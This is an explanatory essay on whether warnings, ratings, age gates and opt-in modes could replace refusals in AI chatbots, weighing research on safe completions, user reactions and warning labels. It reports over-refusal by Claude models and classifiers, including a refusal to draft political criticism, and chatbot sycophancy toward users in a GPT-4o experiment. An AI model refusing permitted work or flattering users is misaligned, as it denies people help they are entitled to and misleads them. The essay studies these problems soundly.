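# Can warnings and ratings replace refusals in AI chatbots?

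## What would warnings, ratings and age gates have to replace?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and write text on request. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to predict how text continues. Without further training, the model does not reliably decline requests, so developers train it to decline some, such as those for weapon instructions, a stranger's home address and, in many products, pornography. Declining all or part of a request is usually called refusal.

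Critics complain that refusals block harmless requests along with harmful ones, and that a company should not decide what an adult may read. Films and video games with troubling material commonly carry a label or an age limit, and an adult who has seen the label may go ahead. Whether chatbots could work the same way depends on what refusals do now, how well they do it, and what drawbacks they have.

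### Five measures and one short story

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a sexually explicit short story about two invented adults. If the chatbot refuses, it withholds the story from everyone who asks, whatever their age or reasons. The chatbot may also write the romance but leave out the sex, which is still a refusal because it omits part of what the user asked for.

A warning is a message about a risk, shown before or with the content. It is meant to influence the user's decision but leaves the content available. For the story, it could be a notice of explicit sexual material, placed above the text or on a screen before it, and the user could then read on or turn back. A disclaimer is a warning about the limits of the source, such as the small-print notice under many chat windows that the chatbot can make mistakes. It would do little for the story, which isn't presented as true.

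A rating also works through somebody's decision, but that decision comes earlier. It is a short public judgement of what a product contains or what age it suits. Its content descriptor names what is present, such as violence or sexual content. The industry often sets up and pays for the rating body that assigns it. No such body can rate the story itself, because the story did not exist until the user asked for it. The body would have to rate the chatbot or one of its modes, and the person who reads the rating may be a parent choosing an app rather than the user.

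An age gate gives minors less access than adults, or none. If a sixteen-year-old asks for an explicit story, the chatbot refuses or writes a tamer one, while an adult who makes the same request gets the explicit version. The company therefore has to find out whether a user is a minor. It can ask for a date of birth, check a document, or estimate the answer from behaviour and account data, a technique known as age prediction.

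An opt-in mode also controls access, but the user decides whether to turn it on. The restricted content is off by default, as in the adult mode that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced. Anyone who never looks for the setting gets sex scenes that happen off the page.

Companies can combine these measures. For example, a company would normally put an opt-in mode for explicit fiction behind an age gate. It would need some content rating to decide what to restrict, and it would still refuse minors. "Replacing" refusals therefore usually means refusing fewer people on fewer subjects rather than abolishing refusals.

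### How developers train a chatbot to refuse

Safety training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including polite refusals. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a scoring program called a reward model grades them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how the company long used these stages to teach models to comply fully with some requests and refuse others outright. Later models such as o3 learned to reason over a written policy before answering (OpenAI has one for each category of risk, including "Erotic"), but they still either complied or refused.

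This design is weak because the model judges the request, and above all the intention it seems to reveal. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small firework charge from a distance, first in the dry wording of an engineering exercise and then with an opening that asked how to light the charge. Both versions requested the same information, but o3 answered the first completely and refused the second in a single sentence. Users can evade refusals in many other ways, and *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive alternatives, calls refusal-centred safety shallow and brittle.

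OpenAI's replacement, which it built into GPT-5 in 2025, moves the judgement from the request to the answer. A safe completion is an answer that helps as far as it safely can and leaves out the dangerous detail. During fine-tuning the model learns three ways to respond: a direct answer where the request is harmless, a safe completion where the policy restricts the content without banning it, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives where no part of the request is safe to fulfil. In the reinforcement stage each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward *r* is their product:

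*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. With invented scores, a step-by-step guide might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but barely helpful, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A broad overview of commonly known methods, which OpenAI's revised policy permits, could get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and training pushes the model towards that answer. The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, so a refusal that gives clear reasons and a workable alternative scores higher than a curt one. Reviewers used to ask whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but the policy's test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Intention still matters, since a user who announces a plan to blow up a building gets a refusal even to general questions.

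Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, and ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. Unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful with the newer method. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

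OpenAI was testing its own method, and o3 and GPT-5 differ in more than safety training. The comparison between the controlled pair of models is better evidence. It found modest gains in safety overall, but a slight loss on openly malicious requests for illicit help. The gain in helpfulness is harder to dispute because it appeared in every comparison.

Safe completion is less useful for the explicit story. It suits requests whose danger lies in a detail that the model can leave out, and most of the dual-use prompts in OpenAI's data concerned illicit behaviour. Removing the explicit passages from an erotic story turns it into a different story. If a safe completion has already explained a dangerous procedure in general terms, only the dangerous part is left to release behind a warning. With erotica, the part left out is what the adult wanted, and the danger to that adult is much less obvious.

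### What refusing costs

The most obvious problem with refusals is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. It has become rare on developers' own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the safety document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, gives the model's rate as 0.23% of benign requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The mistakes clustered around chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics.

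Those results describe the model, but people use a product with further safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its strongest models. These separate programs detect and block exchanges on high-risk subjects. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a blocked request could go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its questions on biology and cybersecurity. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a statement from Anthropic that more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback.

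These numbers are compatible, because most people use a chatbot for months without triggering a biology filter, while a biologist may trigger it every morning. By September Anthropic had reduced the false alarms, although it still accepted that its classifiers would block some benign or borderline uses. Its remedy for biologists is Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Only individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access. This restriction works much like an age gate, but it depends on professional standing instead of age.

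Measuring over-refusal requires deciding which requests are harmless, and in politics people dispute that decision. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its content decisions, examines how models handle political requests. Some of the refusals it collected were very short and gave no reason, while others cited law, company policy or safety, and the Board thought this variety was likely to confuse users. One response from Claude Opus 4 stated that political material criticising governments, especially for use in protests, might put people at risk, and that such work lay outside its "appropriate role". Criticism of a government is a central case of protected speech, and a user who gets no consistent reason cannot tell whether a law, a company rule or a mistake led to the refusal.

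Critics also object to the moral tone of refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as gatekeepers that carry ethical judgements, whether developers wrote these in or the model picked them up in training. To measure how often such judgements appear, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which declined in 77% of cases and complied fully or partly in 21%. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and only 6% cited the company's own rules. Some 39% also offered a safer alternative, much as developers intend with safe-completion training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Even on prompts about suicide and self-harm, about 40% of refusals expressed disapproval of the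 request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

The prompts in that study were harmful, so it offers evidence about how chatbots refuse but little about whether they refuse requests they should answer. The free-expression critique is stronger on that second question, but it doesn't directly support warnings. A chatbot that refuses to draft a protest leaflet should draft it without a warning, since a warning would still treat the request as risky, though more mildly. Warnings are a serious alternative only for requests that carry some real risk, where there was a reason to refuse.

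### How users react

Several studies have asked people what they think of refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes most carefully between ways of refusing. It collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot answers from 480 people in the United States. Each participant received neutral-looking questions and a motive to adopt when asking them. For instance, a participant might request classic jokes as a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or as someone looking for jokes to use against a group of people. The participant then saw one of five prepared replies: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, "partial compliance", or a full answer.

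Partial compliance meant giving general information on the subject but nothing the user could act on. It did by far the best of the four replies that held something back, and it lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and similar qualities less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive participants had adopted made almost no difference to their ratings, which depended on whether the reply matched their expectations. They liked full answers best, even when playing someone with malicious aims.

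The participants were acting a part and reading prepared replies to single questions, so their irritation may differ from that of a person with a real need. Zheng and colleagues also made partial compliance deliberately vague, with no phrase that would reveal a refusal, so some of its popularity may come from users not realising that anything was missing. OpenAI's safe completions can state what they leave out. A full answer with a warning is more open still, since it states the risk and withholds nothing, but the experiment's five replies did not include one.

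That combination appears in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025). The data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them and used it to sort the answers in 49,938 comparisons. One of his categories, the "ethical disclaimer", covers answers that give a warning in place of a refusal. These answers raise an ethical concern but still do the task, such as a reply that discourages gambling and then supplies the betting formula.

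| Kind of answer in Pasch's data | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a disclaimer about the model's limits | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

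Users strongly disfavored ethical refusals, which won only 4% of comparisons with ordinary answers. Ethical warnings did not detectably lower an answer's win rate. Refusals did somewhat better when the request was plainly objectionable, and when they were detailed and engaged with the question.

The table supports the claim that a word of caution on top of a real answer does not annoy people much, but it does not show that replacing refusals with warnings would lift a company's win rate from 8% to 38%. Nobody assigned the two treatments at random, and the questions that drew a warning were probably milder than those that drew a refusal, as betting is milder than hacking. Ethical disclaimers also made up only 2.9% of the hand-labelled answers, which gave the classifier about 100 examples to learn from. The comparisons were made before 2025, when refusals tended to be shorter and more formulaic.

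Companies have reason to care about such preferences. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) use data from the same website, by then renamed LMArena, to model how refusals influence which chatbot people choose and whether they send risky requests. From this they model how moderation policies affect market shares. On that view, a strict developer risks losing users to a more permissive one, and would be under pressure to soften refusals even if no critic had raised free expression.

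A more recent experiment shows that satisfaction can be a poor guide. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 599 people 18 questions each on everyday subjects such as health, law and finance, with prepared answers. Some answers were correct and others were hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods from a language model. Each group saw none, two or four refusals among the 18 answers. Participants liked correct answers best, hallucinations next and refusals least, although they rated hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers. When two of the 18 answers were refusals, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

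The refusals in this experiment had nothing to do with danger. Where the chatbot gave a reason, it was that it had found too little information or that the information conflicted, so the result does not transfer directly to a request for an explicit story or a poison. It is still strong evidence that people can suspect an answer is wrong and prefer it to no answer. Similarly, in the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants playing malicious users were happiest when the chatbot helped them. Neither experiment, nor the votes in Chatbot Arena, recorded whether anybody came to harm afterwards, and a person injured with the help of an answer would have had no vote. User studies can show that refusals leave users less satisfied, but other kinds of evidence are needed to show how much harm refusals prevent.

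### What a warning has to achieve

An effective refusal needs no cooperation from the user, but a warning depends on the user to notice it, understand it and recognize that it applies to their case. Noticing it is hard in a chat window, where cautionary phrases appear often and look like the text around them. Even a reader who understands the words "This may be inaccurate" still has to work out which sentence of a medical answer is doubtful.

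The user must also act on the warning, and the action needed depends on the risk. A notice on the explicit story works if people who would rather avoid such a story turn back, even if other adults understand the notice and read on. A warning on an answer about mixing medicines fails if the user reads on and disregards it. Anyone who proposes a warning should be able to say what the user is supposed to do in response.

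These three conditions multiply. With invented figures, if nine users in ten notice a warning, nine in ten of those understand it and one in three of those act on it, the warning changes the conduct of about 27% of users (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.33). Whether that is enough depends on how bad the harm is and how well the refusal worked. Even with refusal training, reviewers in the human evaluation by Yuan and colleagues judged about 13% of the model's answers unsafe. For a mild harm, a warning that stops fewer people may still be the better choice, given how much users dislike refusals and how often the blocked request was innocent. For a grave harm, the gap between 27% and 87%, the share of answers not judged unsafe, would be hard to justify, though the comparison is rough.

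The last condition is that the person who reads the warning must be the one who would bear the harm, however the warning is worded or designed. An adult deciding whether to read an explicit story more or less meets this condition, since any distress or regret will be their own. The condition fails when someone wants help composing threats to a former partner. He may understand the warning and respond by being more careful, but the former partner, who would bear the harm, will never have seen it.

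## Do warning labels change what people do?

Researchers have tested warnings on cigarettes, false news, distressing pictures and dangerous websites for much longer than warnings in chatbots. The results range from a browser warning that stopped more than nine in ten users to a blurred picture that about 85% of people chose to uncover. They vary partly because the researchers measured different things. A label can get people to notice it, change what they believe, lead them to avoid something, or reduce the harm they suffer, and showing that people noticed a label doesn't show that it reduced harm.

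### Cigarette packs

Cigarettes are a favourable case for warning labels, because the danger is beyond dispute and someone who smokes a pack a day may see the pack about 7,300 times a year, according to *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015). The paper combined 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants, that compared text-only warnings with pictorial ones. The pictorial warnings did better on 12 of 17 outcomes. Among other things, they held attention better, provoked stronger emotions and made people more inclined to quit. However, most of the experiments did not measure smoking itself.

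*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought in their cigarettes each week for labelling. Half were randomly assigned to get one of the text warnings that American packs had carried on the side since 1985. The others got a warning with a picture across the top half of the front and back. Over four weeks, 40% of the picture group tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

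Pictures led about six more of every 100 smokers to try quitting and about two more to stop for a week. Across millions of smokers, that is a valuable result for a cheap measure, but the change in behavior is small and self-reported. The trial also compared a strong warning with a weak one, so it doesn't estimate the effect of having a warning rather than none.

A warning label can change what people do without changing what they believe. In *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019) analysed the same trial and found that the pictures led to more quit attempts because they were unpleasant, kept the subject in smokers' minds and started conversations. Smokers' beliefs and attitudes barely changed, and no part of the effect came from a greater sense of risk. Smokers in the picture group also made more effort to avoid looking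 at the warnings, and those who did so made more attempts to quit.

Warning labels can also change what people think without changing what they do. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) followed 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, participants bought cigarettes through the study in ordinary American packs, blank packs, or packs with Australian warning images, such as a gangrenous foot. Smokers with the graphic packs enjoyed their cigarettes less and thought more about quitting. But all three groups ended up smoking about two fewer cigarettes a day, and saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference between them.

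This trial casts doubt on large effects but does not rule out modest ones. After three months, 5.5% of the graphic group and 4.7% of the ordinary group had gone 30 days without a cigarette. Because so few people quit, the results are consistent with anything from a two-thirds reduction in the odds of quitting to nearly a fourfold increase. The modest benefit that Brewer and colleagues found is well within that range. Many participants also smoked cigarettes from other packs, which reduced their exposure to the packs they were assigned.

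Neither trial had a group that saw no warnings, but *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) included one. For three weeks, 1,029 American cigar smokers answered regular online surveys. One group saw mock packs with graphic warnings, another saw packs with the existing text warnings, and the third saw no packs. At the end, about 40% of the graphic group reported a recent attempt to quit, compared with about 30% of each other group. However, the graphic group also had a higher rate at the start. Its increase was significantly larger than the text group's, but not significantly larger than that of the group that saw no packs.

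The text warnings did no better than no warning at getting people to try to quit, stub out a cigar early or forgo one. This is discouraging for chatbots, because text warnings are the form closest to the small print under a chat window. Familiarity may partly explain the result, since participants had already seen warnings on most of the cigar packs they came across.

Hardly any of this research measures harm, since the diseases take decades to develop. Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) came closer than most in *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*. A hundred young waterpipe smokers each completed two 45-minute sessions, one with a pictorial warning on the device and one without. Measurements including carbon monoxide in the breath indicated lower exposure to toxic substances with the warning. Each smoker had only one session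 with the warning, so the study cannot show how long the benefit would last.

### Labels on false news

Fact-checkers' labels are meant to change beliefs directly. When professional fact-checkers judge a social media post false, the platform can attach a notice to it and leave the post up. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in the United States. Participants saw a mix of true and false headlines, and whether most of the false ones carried a label was decided at random. In ten of the experiments, participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and in the other eleven they said whether they would share them.

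Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so if 40 people in 100 would have shared a false story without a label, about 30 would still share it with one. Even among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, labels reduced belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7% on average.

*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) lists several possible reasons why labels work. People may worry about their reputation if they share something publicly marked as false. A label may also prompt them to look harder at a headline and find their own reasons to doubt it. Either would let a label work on someone who doesn't respect the people behind it.

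Figures from the platforms are useful because they reflect real decisions about sharing, whereas surveys measure hypothetical ones. *Fact-checking works* (2024, updated 2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, includes some of these figures. According to Meta, at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a post gave up when they saw that a fact-checker had found it untrue. On TikTok, the average was about 31% for videos marked as "unverified content". These percentages probably overstate the labels' effect, because some users would have changed their minds anyway and there was no comparison group without labels. Maldita.es also has a stake in the result because it takes part in Meta's fact-checking programme.

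Labels on false stories are an exception to the rule that a warning should reach whoever would bear the harm, because sharing a false story mostly harms other people. The labels can still protect those people because most people who share false news don't want to deceive anyone. Someone who knows a story is false and wants to spread it learns nothing from the label. In *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), Martel called labels useful but wanted platforms to keep other options, such as removal, for potentially more harmful content.

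### Distressing material

A trigger warning, or content warning, is a notice that upcoming material may distress people, especially those with a traumatic past. *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings* (Charles, Hare-Duke and colleagues, 2022) explains that warnings in the arts mainly give people information so that they can choose for themselves, while health professionals have more responsibility to prevent a traumatic reaction. A warning that almost nobody heeds might therefore still serve its purpose in a gallery, but not in a clinic.

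Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined the experiments on such warnings in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023). The Australian website Life in Mind gives the figures from their 2022 preprint, which covered 12 reports. The figures are effect sizes (*d*), the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. An effect size of 0.2 usually counts as small. The brackets show the range of values that fits the data.

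| Outcome | Effect of a trigger warning (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 0.43 (0.09 to 0.77) |
| Distress after seeing it | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) |
| Avoiding the material | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) |
| Understanding it, in teaching | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

People evidently noticed the warnings, since they became more anxious while they waited for the material. But the warnings did not make the material easier to bear, and hardly anyone used them to avoid it. In the published version, warnings either had no effect on avoidance or, in some circumstances, drew people towards the material.

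Instagram's sensitive-content screens make avoidance easier than most trigger warnings do. The app blurs a graphic picture and puts a warning on top, and the user can tap to uncover the picture or keep scrolling. In the two studies in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, between 80% and 85% of participants said they would uncover such a picture or did so. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered.

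People might uncover a single screened picture out of initial curiosity, so Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) placed a series of screened pictures among neutral and pleasant images in *To look or not to look*. About 85% of participants uncovered the first screened picture, and 52.7% uncovered every one. Again, vulnerable participants were no more cautious than the rest.

A related paper, *A nervous wait* (2023), describes the task in more detail and allows a slightly more favorable reading of the warnings. In five minutes with a mock Instagram feed, 263 participants uncovered 71% of the negative pictures on average. They left the other 29% covered, whereas an unscreened feed would have shown those pictures without a tap. The study may also have encouraged participants to look, because the researchers had told them to expect questions about the images. However, the researchers excluded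 34 people who said they had uncovered pictures because the task seemed to require it.

The same paper also reports that warning screens raised anxiety by themselves and brought no emotional benefit when the picture appeared. In one experiment, participants saw either warning screens or plain grey masks, with no option to uncover anything. In another, half the participants saw a screen before each negative picture and half saw the pictures without screens.

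People may behave differently on their own phones than as paid participants in a laboratory task, so Bridgland, Moeck and Takarangi asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary of their social media use for seven days. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* reports that nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning still viewed the content. That figure probably includes everyone who looked at least some of the time, since *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) reports that about 11% consistently avoided the material and more than a third always looked.

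Nearly half the participants saw a warning during the week, and those who did saw about four on average. More than half gave curiosity as their main reason for looking at the material. Participants with higher scores for post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression did not avoid it more often. The diaries cannot show that warnings caused the curiosity, because they did not record how often the same people looked at similar material without a warning. They also did not record how participants felt afterwards.

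A warning has not failed if an informed adult looks anyway and has no regrets. The more troubling finding is that the people the designers most wanted to protect went ahead as often as everyone else. Symptoms don't perfectly predict who a particular picture will hurt, but the same result appears in the laboratory and in daily life.

### Browser warnings and habituation

Web browsers provide the best data on what people do when a warning interrupts them. They also combine warnings with something like refusal. Browsers show a warning that users can override if the alarm may be false, but an error page that users cannot get past if an attack is certainly under way.

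In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what users did after 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings that they could override. The warnings covered malware (sites that may infect a computer), phishing (sites that trick people into giving away passwords) and SSL errors. SSL encrypts a connection and checks the website's identity. An SSL error can mean that someone is intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has set up SSL incorrectly.

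| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that users click through nearly every warning. In one, more than 40% of participants later said that the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Outside the laboratory, users facing real risks heeded most warnings. The telemetry covered only people who had agreed to share data, and it counted decisions rather than infections or thefts. But nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, so users who turned back very probably avoided a dangerous site.

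Chrome's SSL warning, which users overrode 70.2% of the time, is the exception. One likely reason is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal as it repeats. Chrome showed the warning on every visit to a faulty site, whereas Firefox by default saved a user's decision to accept the risk. The most common error, an unrecognised issuer of the site's certificate, caused 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users overrode those warnings 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and users overrode those 57.4% of the time. Users also overrode the more common warning faster, taking less than 1.7 seconds about half the time, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

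Frequency may be only part of the explanation. An expired certificate may surprise people more because it often appears on a site that worked last week. Chrome also blocked access outright to some important sites where users might have been most careful, so the warnings they could bypass were for less worrying cases. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this blocking could explain at most 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers.

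Cigarette warnings also lose some of their effect over time. One study in the review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* found this decline with both graphic and text warnings, though Canada's lasted better than Britain's. *Effectiveness of Text-Only Cigarette Health Warnings in Japan* cites evidence of the same decline in the United States and Mauritius. Governments can commission new pictures every few years, but people who see warnings from a browser or chatbot several times a day may stop paying attention much sooner.

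Google next tried to improve Chrome's warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced the technical language with short, plain sentences under the title "Your connection is not private" (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They hoped that users would understand the threat, or at least stay safe. In 7,537 survey responses, comprehension remained low for both their text and the warnings in rival browsers.

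The researchers kept more users safe through what they call opinionated design. The button back to safety was bright blue, while users who wanted to continue had to open another panel to find a grey link. Felt later presented results for three designs, each with more than 4,000 cases. With the final design, 58.3% of users turned back, compared with 30.9% and 32.1% for the others. After Google released it to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

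Layout thus changed what users did when clearer wording had not. This is a problem for anyone who prefers warnings to refusals because warnings respect an adult's judgement, since a user who turns back because of a blue button has been steered rather than informed. Felt and colleagues would have preferred users to understand the warning, and treated obedience as the fallback. There is less reason to expect a large effect from a warning that leaves people freer to decide.

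### Warnings to people who are looking for illegal material

Browser users generally want to avoid the danger, but some people seek out what a warning is about. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues, criminologists and computer scientists in Australia and Britain, tested warnings on such people with a decoy website that advertised "barely legal" pornography. They randomly assigned whether visitors who tried to enter saw a warning first. Visitors who saw a message about the law or about the police's ability to trace them were more likely to turn back than those who saw no message. Visitors could dismiss the message and continue, so the experiment isolates the effect of a warning.

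Joel Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues later evaluated a system on Pornhub's British site for people who searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse. The site blocked these searches and showed users a deterrent message and a chatbot that directed them to a confidential helpline. Such searches declined over the evaluation. The decline is evidence for a warning combined with a refusal, but it doesn't show what the message would have achieved if the site had still returned results.

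### Why some labels work better than others

No experiment has compared all these labels on one scale, and the products differ in too many ways to rank them strictly. But four differences help explain the pattern.

One possible explanation for the difference is that fact-checkers' labels are more specific than trigger warnings. A fact-checker's label makes a definite claim about a single post, while a trigger warning may consist of only the letters "TW". The gap between Meta's 53% and TikTok's 31% fits this explanation, since Meta's "false" is more definite than TikTok's "unverified", although the companies may have counted differently. But more precise wording doesn't always help. People uncovered content equally often with two versions of Instagram's text, and Bridgland told Dolan that several recent attempts to improve trigger warnings had failed.

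People also pay less attention to warnings as they get used to them. Akhawe and Felt advise designers to estimate how often a warning will appear before they introduce it. Putting a warning on every borderline request would make people less likely to heed the serious ones, so a company that wants those heeded has to leave many mild risks unmarked.

People heed a warning more readily when they have an easy alternative. Someone who decides not to share a false story loses almost nothing, and someone who leaves an infected website can usually find another. A smoker who quits faces withdrawal, which helps explain why even vivid warning pictures persuaded so few to stop. But an easy alternative has little effect on a person who wants exactly what the label describes. Most people uncovered a blurred photograph, even though they could easily have scrolled past it.

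For a warning to work, people must also believe that continuing could harm them. Malware can ruin a computer, a false post can embarrass the person who shares it, and an illegal search can lead to prosecution. Small obstacles, such as extra clicks, have less effect. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to override and Firefox's took one, yet more Chrome users continued. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third. Felt and colleagues cite later estimates that such obstacles increase the share of people who turn back by between 2% and 15%, depending on how much effort each step takes.

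Warnings are more likely to change behaviour when they reveal an unwelcome fact. Few people want a virus or a false story, so a label that identifies one gives them a reason to stop. Adults who have just requested a sexually explicit story learn nothing unwelcome from a label saying that it is explicit, and most will read on. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime also knows what the help is for, so to deter them, a warning would have to identify a risk to them personally.

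## Do warnings inside a chatbot work?

A warning that a chatbot may be mistaken or may be flattering its user is unwelcome news, so it should have a fair chance of changing behaviour. Researchers have tested such warnings in several randomised experiments, most published in 2026, covering flattery, false answers and political persuasion. None compared a warning with a refusal, so they measure what warnings achieve in a chat window but not how much protection users would lose if warnings replaced refusals.

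### A banner above a flattering chatbot

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning banner protects people from it. Each of the 2,610 participants remembered a real dispute like one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

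About a quarter of participants saw no banner. The others saw one of three above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The most severe added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and said whether they ought to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves.

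The table gives the main results as effect sizes (*d*) against the group without a banner, with the plausible range in brackets.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | no detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
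| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot's integrity a little less. People also rated it as less competent and less objective, by about 0.11 in each case. Even the largest of these effects (*d* = −0.18) is small. If one participant were picked at random from that group and one from the group without a banner, the person without the banner would report more trust about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the banner made no difference.

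People's views of their own conflict barely changed, and neither flattery warning reliably made them less sure they were right or more willing to make amends. But the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. Before it began, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and decided to count a banner as ineffective only if its range of plausible benefits stayed below that. By this standard, the mildest and most severe banners were ineffective at increasing people's intention to repair the conflict. But the two flattery warnings could have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.19 or 0.20. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results.

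The same pattern may hold for politics. *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### Changing the chatbot instead

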